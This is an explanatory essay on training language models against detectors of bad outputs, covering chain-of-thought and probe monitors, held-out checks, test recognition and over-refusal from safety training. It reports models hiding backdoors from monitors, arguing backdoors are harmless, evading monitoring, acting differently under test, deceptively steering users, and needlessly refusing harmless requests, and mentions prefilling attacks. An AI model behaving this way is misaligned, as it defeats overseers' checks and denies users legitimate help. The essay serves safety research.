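John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects even to training on detectors of bad outputs. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his view, human feedback fixes some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, so the problems that remain are harder to notice and correct. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant fits this description, because after filtering stopped its lies, it began quietly talking users out of booking instead. Developers who accepted Wentworth's argument in full would have to give up most of the training that makes current models usable. According to the essay, the main alternative is to write the desired goals directly into a model using a deep understanding of its internals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

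Zvi Mowshowitz's ban, mentioned earlier, rules out training on written reasoning as well as internals but permits training on outputs. The case for it is that developers need a way to tell when good-looking outputs come from bad reasoning. Once training has optimised the reasoning to look good too, they lose that check, probably just when they most need it. Eliezer Yudkowsky shares the worry that such training partly rewards concealment.

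Neel Nanda replies that all training relies on imperfect proxies, which applies to outputs as much as to internals. He also points out that two models may give the same safe answer, one for good reasons and the other only because it recognises that it is in training. A grader that reads only the answers has to reward both models equally, while a detector that reads internals might tell them apart.

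Bronson Schoen replied that the important thing is to have a held-out detector. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its internals. If the developer trains directly on internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the internals may have become misleading, and there is nothing deeper to check them against. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

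Nanda answered that "internals" covers many different detectors. If training defeats linear probes, non-linear ones may still work, and if it defeats a probe for one concept, probes for other concepts may still work. He thinks a frozen probe is fairly safe to train against, because the developer can probably fit a new one afterwards. He worries more about refitting the probe throughout training, which might make the model's internals hard to probe. He suspects that refitting would, unfortunately, also be more effective.

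The probe experiments described earlier support the second half of that prediction. Refitted probes worked far better than frozen ones, and the feared loss of readability did not appear, at least after brief training. These results are encouraging for Nanda's view, but a fresh linear probe is closely related to the probes used in training, so it hardly meets Schoen's demand for a detector that the developer can trust to be uncompromised.

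The two are closer on written reasoning. Nanda says training on reasoning turned out to be much riskier than training on outputs, though this wasn't obvious in advance. Reasoning is easy to read and has proved useful for catching misbehaviour, so the developer has more to lose by training on it. The essay's author would still allow some training on reasoning, such as rewarding it for being legible, where that reward doesn't conflict with the reward for the final output. For internals, the most defensible position seems to be allowing training only after the developer has identified a different kind of detector and tested it on known failures.

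### What OpenAI says its graders may see

OpenAI's public guidelines are closest to Mowshowitz's position on reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

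According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. They also say that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors that do read it. OpenAI also recommends tracking how often models recognise that they are in a test, with thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use inside or outside the company.

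A rule about graders doesn't prevent other training from shaping a model's reasoning. In the supervised stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, the model learns to reproduce reasoning about safety rules as well as the final answer. In the original version, the judge in the reinforcement learning stage did not see the reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* judges the supervised stage to be probably safe, partly because copying examples gives the model little freedom to invent hidden reasoning. Schoen criticizes OpenAI for using the method without measuring whether it caused concealment.

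GPT-6 Astra shows why the check on reasoning matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. The model is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and when OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. In one test of control over reasoning of moderate length, Astra altered its reasoning as instructed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

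On its own, a halved flag count could mean that a model misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more. If a monitor catches 80% of 100 bad actions, it raises 80 flags. A later count of 40 could come from 50 bad actions at the same detection rate, or from 100 bad actions at a detection rate of 40%. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests of whether it stays within its authorised scope, and most of the evidence that it evades monitors comes from tests in which it was asked to evade them. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* questions whether the apparent improvements are all good news. It also doubts OpenAI's claim that a new technique called recurrent depth had little or nothing to do with the decline in monitorability. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the model's reasoning.

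### A workable split

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment. A developer can't keep them all out and has to decide which to reserve. For targeted feedback, a reasonable division would have three levels:

| Use | Suitable detectors | What the results may change |
|---|---|---|
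| Training | Output classifiers, user flags, model graders, reviewers' verdicts | The model's weights |
| Development tests | Benchmarks and judges that training doesn't use | The choice between training methods |
| Final test | New human testers, monitors of written reasoning, newly fitted probes | Whether to release the model |

Detectors that monitor a deployed model don't fit neatly into this table. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system in which classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. If a developer trains on what such a system finds, as they would with targeted feedback, the system moves to the first row and the developer needs a different detector for the last row.

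Saving all the best detectors for testing would also be a mistake, because a model trained against one narrow detector can easily evade it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. When a monitor read only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors. When a second monitor read both the reasoning and the code, the model used its reasoning to argue that the backdoor was harmless. When the model was trained against both monitors at once, its reasoning no longer helped it succeed without alerting the second monitor. The essay also cites Josh Levy's criticism of Baker and colleagues' experiment, in which the monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its actions. Levy argues that this made hiding the plan easier than solving the task honestly.

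#### When detectors share blind spots

A held-out detector helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the detectors used in training. In MacDermott's example, the first test left 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models. Suppose the developer adds a second test that also passes 90% of aligned models.

| Remaining misaligned models that also fool the second test | Share of final survivors that are aligned |
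|---|---|
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 90% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 50% |

The second test adds nothing in the last row, even if it looks good on its own. Karne found that most pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the top row is optimistic.

Developers should choose a held-out detector by how many of the training detector's misses it catches. Suppose the training detector misses 20 of 100 known failures. One candidate catches 82 of the 100, but only 4 of the 20 that the training detector missed. Another catches 60, including 10 of those 20. The second is worse overall but much more useful as a check. Developers can measure this overlap by training models to misbehave in known ways and running each detector on them, although the failures left after real training may be harder to find than the planted ones.

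Two language-model judges from the same developer, applying the same policy, probably share many mistakes. A judge and a group of human testers should share fewer, and so should a detector that reads text and a probe that reads activations. But Karne found that probes, too, became less sensitive to exactly the requests the model went on to answer, so using different kinds of evidence doesn't guarantee that two detectors' mistakes will be independent.

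#### When the model recognises the test

Even a detector that was never used in training can mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of its models is better at recognising tests, often from small inconsistencies in simulated tools. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real coding sessions.

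The models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. They mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones. Their beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, which calls for ignoring suspicious text. The tests only approximately matched the real sessions, but the result shows that the error can go in either direction, so a developer can't correct for it by assuming that models always look safer under test.

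Training on cases that resemble the final test may make a model better at recognizing tests. A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* believes that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases and that the model became more aware of evaluations as a result. If so, a developer who turns every failed test into training data corrects the model but also makes the test easier for it to recognize. The model is less likely to mistake real sessions held out from training for a test, but harmful outputs are so rare in them that they can reveal only fairly common failures.

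Someone outside the training team can also hold the final test. Apollo Research argues that developers must be able to show, among other things, that training didn't reward subversion and that monitors would detect subversive reasoning. It also argues that outside evaluators need deep and lasting access to verify this. An outside group could report only whether the model passed and keep the failing cases to itself, which would preserve the test for the next model. But if the model failed, the developer wouldn't know what to fix. Releasing a few of the failures for training is a sensible compromise, provided that the evaluators can replace them with new ones as fast as they release them.

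## Does concentrating on failures distort the rest of the model's behaviour?

Even a perfect detector of harmful outputs can't show whether training has made a model less useful. Refusals are rarely harmful in themselves, so the detector would flag almost nothing from a model that refused every request. Developers have to test for over-refusal separately, by sending the model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may also make it refuse harmless ones that share their vocabulary.

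### How a model learns to refuse a word

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples. In 100 of them, a user asks how to poison someone, and the model should refuse. The other 900 are everyday requests that never mention poison, and the model should answer them. The model could get all 1,000 right by refusing any request that contains the word "poison", or by refusing whenever the user wants to hurt someone. Both rules fit the training data equally well, but it is easier to recognise a word than an intention.

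If 10,000 users mention poison and 100 of them mean harm, a model following the rule based on intent refuses those 100, while a model following the rule based on the word refuses all 10,000, including gardeners, crime novelists and parents whose child has eaten an unknown berry.

The developer can add matched harmless requests that contain the word but should be answered, such as what to do when a dog has eaten rat poison. The table shows the best a model can do if it relies only on the word. The last column shows how much the total fine-tuning loss would fall if the model learned to recognise intent, counting only the choice between refusing and answering.

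| Matched harmless requests added | Best response to "poison" | Mistakes | Loss saved by recognising intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuse | None | 0 |
| 10 | Refuse | 10 harmless requests refused | 34 |
| 100 | Either | 100 of one kind or the other | 139 |
| 900 | Answer | 100 harmful requests answered | 325 |

Without matched requests, the model gains nothing by learning about intent. With 10 it gains a little, and with 100 it gains about four times as much. The last row has the opposite risk, because nine in ten requests about poison now deserve an answer, so a model that only partly learns to recognise intent will lean towards answering. The matched requests also need variety. If they were all about pets, the model could learn to answer any request that mentions a pet, much as Karne's retrained monitor learnt to treat a writing style as a sign of safety.

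Targeted feedback can easily produce the first row. The developer trains on the outputs that reviewers confirmed as harmful, many of which contain the words that triggered the detector, and discards the false alarms. Those false alarms are matched harmless requests that a reviewer has already checked. In the earlier example of 1,000 reviewed flags, 8 outputs were harmful and 992 were not. Training on some of the 992, where the model's answer was also good, would supply the missing contrast without extra judging. Training on all 992 would be even more lopsided than the last row.

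The method also can't correct over-refusal once it has started. When the model refuses a gardener's harmless question, a detector of harmful outputs has nothing to flag, so the conversation never reaches a reviewer. Each round of training can add refusals without removing any, unless the developer also looks for needless refusals, for example among answers that users rated badly.

### How much safety data is too much?

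In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and varied the number of unsafe instructions they added, from 100 to 2,000. Each unsafe instruction was paired with a safe response written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or 2% to 5% of the data, made its responses much less harmful.

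To measure exaggerated caution, they used 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, a test suite by Röttger and colleagues. There were ten prompts of each of five types:

- words with two meanings ("shoot a photo");
- figures of speech ("kill time");
- harmless targets ("kill weeds in my garden");
- real discrimination against nonsensical groups (why black olives are weaker than men);
- nonsensical discrimination against real groups (why gay people can't time travel).

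The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of these prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests of this kind, as in the first row of the table. OR-Bench, a later and much larger test, applies the same idea using prompts generated by language models.

General ability hardly changed. On three question-answering benchmarks, the model with 2,000 safety examples scored within 0.4 points of the model with none. The model had begun to refuse questions about weeds, but this didn't show up in those scores, so a developer who checks only for lost ability would miss the problem. In Chen and colleagues' study, however, instruction-following got worse with all ten of the chosen fixes, although each drop was within its margin of error.

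Safety training on questions also carried over imperfectly to instructions. Some versions of the model learnt from unsafe questions, such as how to break into a house, and others from the same requests phrased as instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house". The versions trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often. A model can therefore generalise too widely from a word while generalising too little from one sentence form to another.

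### Over-refusal in current models

Developers now test models on both harmful and harmless requests, and the best models seldom refuse harmless ones. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 99.78%, but it refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

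The trade-off is still visible in models from 2026. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of Claude Code, its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

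Some models respond safely to harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests, with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models and is also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgemental caveats. OpenAI built its main safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This makes the tests demanding, but they probably also exaggerate a new model's improvement, because the older models score poorly on them by design.

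Successive models differ in so many ways that we can't tell from any of these comparisons which part of training was responsible. Some needless refusals come from separate classifiers rather than from the model's training. Anthropic expects the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, to block some harmless requests.

### Unequal refusals

Over-refusal can affect some groups of people much more than others. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which researchers have used to train more than 200 models. For the harmless part, crowdworkers provoked a model into harmful behaviour and then compared pairs of responses. That part is therefore a large collection of feedback on failures, although crowdworkers, not a detector, found them.

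Much of that feedback was poor. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the responses that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 12% were what a developer would want, such as a clear refusal or an explanation of the harm. Another 44% were harmless only because the model had failed to perform, for example by producing nonsense or asking the user to rephrase. The remaining 44% were harmful, and crowdworkers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

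The researchers then trained three older models that had not had extensive safety training. They used DPO on the helpful part alone, on the full dataset, and on a version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". Models trained on the helpful part alone refused almost nothing. The table shows how often the other models refused XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts.

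| Model | Safe prompts, full data | Safe prompts, identity terms removed | Unsafe prompts, full data | Unsafe prompts, identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 34% | 23% | 61% | 49% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16% | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26% | 21% | 63% | 59% |

Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into all 50 of XSTest's prompts about discrimination. Trained on the full data, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with "older" and 30% of those with "young". "Young" and "old" appear mostly in the helpful part of the dataset, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part. The same thing happened with "poison" in the invented example, but here the words describe people, and those wrongly refused are users who mention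 who they are.

Removing the identity terms lowered refusals of safe prompts for almost every group, which supports this explanation. But the filtered dataset was also smaller, and all three models refused fewer unsafe prompts too. For GPT-2 Large, refusals fell by about 31% on safe prompts and 20% on unsafe ones, so the filtering removed some appropriate caution along with the bias.

The refusal rates are also rough. Chehbouni and colleagues counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, so their counts include some outputs that only expressed confusion. After training on the full data, GPT-2 Large used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, often in statements that it hadn't understood. The researchers think it learnt this from the failed responses that crowdworkers had preferred.

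Targeted feedback could teach the model to refuse harmless prompts that mention certain groups if the detector reacts to the groups' names. Reviewers would see more conversations about those groups and confirm some as harmful, and the resulting training set would contain the names mainly alongside refusals. Developers can check for this by swapping identity terms in otherwise identical harmless prompts and comparing the refusal rates.

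### Safety in the first few words

Safety training can also change too little. Qi and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that the effect of this training is often concentrated in the first few words of a response.

One reason may be that fine-tuning concentrates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Suppose a model is trained to reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The first word is unlikely at first, but once a response begins "I'm sorry, but", the rest of the refusal is already likely. Training therefore mostly changes how the response opens. If a response still opens without a refusal, a harmful continuation may be almost as likely as it was before training.

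Attackers can do this by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Current models are not immune, and Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6, although it improved in most other respects.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how far into a response the change extends by comparing how strongly two training methods suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and the 100th token, suppression averaged 3.3 across three models for standard DPO and 9.0 for Staged-Competence, the paper's own training schedule. Models trained with Staged-Competence also resisted prefilling better. The 200 answers came from the same kind of data as the training set, so the difference might be smaller for unfamiliar kinds of harm.

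A flagged output is useful for deeper training because it shows what a harmful answer looks like once it is under way. A developer can keep its first few sentences and have the reviewer write a continuation in which the model stops and explains why. This gives the model practice at changing course, which a correction written from the beginning doesn't. Qi and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning with a loss designed to preserve the model's probabilities for the first few tokens. This should make safety training harder to undo, but it would also preserve any needless refusals the model had already learnt.

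### Which remedies reduce over-refusal?

#### Adjusting the model's output

The easiest remedies don't change the model's weights. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that when a model refuses a harmless request, its candidates for the next token still include words that would begin a proper answer. The paper's method raises or lowers the probability of a refusal while the model is writing. Averaged over five benchmarks, this cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and raised refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%.

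Other attempts have been less selective. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested ways to avoid needless refusals in four Llama models, such as rephrasing the request or telling the model to ignore a particular word. All of them made the models answer more of the safe prompts, but also more of the unsafe ones. The newest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the best balance between answering safe prompts and refusing unsafe ones.

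A possible reason is that the models can't effectively distinguish malicious requests from the harmless ones they wrongly refuse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* after examining models' internal activations. If this is right, training models to answer more requests in general will affect both kinds, and only training that teaches the difference will solve the problem.

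#### Adding ordinary data

Mixing in ordinary data seems to protect general ability but does much less to reduce over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues' most cautious model was trained on ten ordinary examples for every safety example, and about 73% of the Helpful and Harmless dataset is helpful data. That model and models trained on the Helpful and Harmless dataset still refused many harmless prompts. Ordinary requests seldom contain the words the model has learnt to refuse, so they don't teach it that harmless requests can contain those words too.

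Matched harmless examples counteract over-refusal. The best evidence is from Mu and colleagues, whose model went from refusing every acceptable request to answering most of them after they added more examples of bad refusals. The two versions may have differed in other ways, but the improvement is large. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* proposes a related remedy, contrastive refinement.

#### A KL penalty

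A KL penalty ought to limit over-refusal, but because it is averaged over training prompts, it can stay small despite a large change in a narrow area. Suppose the original model refuses 2% of harmless requests about poison, and the retrained model refuses 98%. The divergence on those requests is at least 3.7. If only one training prompt in 1,000 is a harmless request about poison, the average divergence rises by about 0.004, too little to restrain training. If no training prompt is such a request, the change doesn't affect the penalty.

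Chehbouni and colleagues' results suggest that a KL penalty isn't enough to stop models from refusing safe prompts. They trained with DPO, which has one built in, and their models still refused between 16% and 34% of safe prompts after training on the full data. They tried only one penalty strength, so a stronger one might have done better. Measuring the penalty on borderline harmless requests should also help, because the change in the model's behaviour on those requests would then make up a large part of the average.

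#### Corrections that help safely

The remaining remedy is to change how the model learns to respond to risky requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. If the corrected answer to a question about poison explains the dangers and where to get help, a model that applies the correction too widely will give a cautious answer to a gardener's harmless question instead of no answer.

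Yuan and colleagues tested this idea by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. They trained one to either comply or refuse. They trained the other to give safe completions, which means choosing between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

An automated grader compared the two versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear, slightly less safe on openly malicious requests, and about equally safe otherwise. Among safe responses, its helpfulness score was slightly higher on harmless prompts and more than a point higher on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4. The larger gain is partly due to the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and a response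 with safety advice scores 2.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy largely agreed. They judged 2,000 prompts, all related to illicit behaviour:

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Responses judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% |

Reviewers also rated a third fewer responses from the safe-completion version as clearly unsafe. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

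This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers changed only the safety training. But OpenAI designed both methods and most of the tests, and a partial answer can still be a poor one for someone with a legitimate need, such as a firework technician who asks the pyrotechnics question.

### Is the focus on flagged outputs to blame?

Safety training can cause over-refusal even when it doesn't focus on flagged outputs. Bianchi and colleagues drew unsafe requests at random from an existing dataset and had GPT-3.5 write the responses, so they used neither a detector nor the model's own failures. Their most cautious model still mishandled more than half of the harmless test prompts. Shallow change also seems to be a general problem, since Qi and colleagues found it in models that had been through ordinary safety training.

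None of these studies separates the effect of focusing on flagged outputs from the effect of safety training in general. Bianchi and colleagues changed the amount of safety data, and Yuan and colleagues changed the kind of response the model learns. Chehbouni and colleagues came closest by changing which topics the data covered. Removing the identity terms eliminated about a third of GPT-2 Large's refusals of safe prompts, a sixth of OPT's and none of Pythia's. This suggests that a skewed selection can matter a good deal, but the skew came from crowdworkers' choice of topics, not from a detector.

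Flagging probably adds to the distortion, because detectors react to particular words and styles, which then become overrepresented in the training set. How much it adds should depend on whether the developer trains only on confirmed harm and whether the corrections are refusals. Before training, the developer can check for this problem by taking each word that often sets off the detector and counting how many examples containing it end in a refusal and how many end in an answer. If all 100 examples that mention poison end in a refusal, the model will probably also refuse gardeners who ask about poison for pests.
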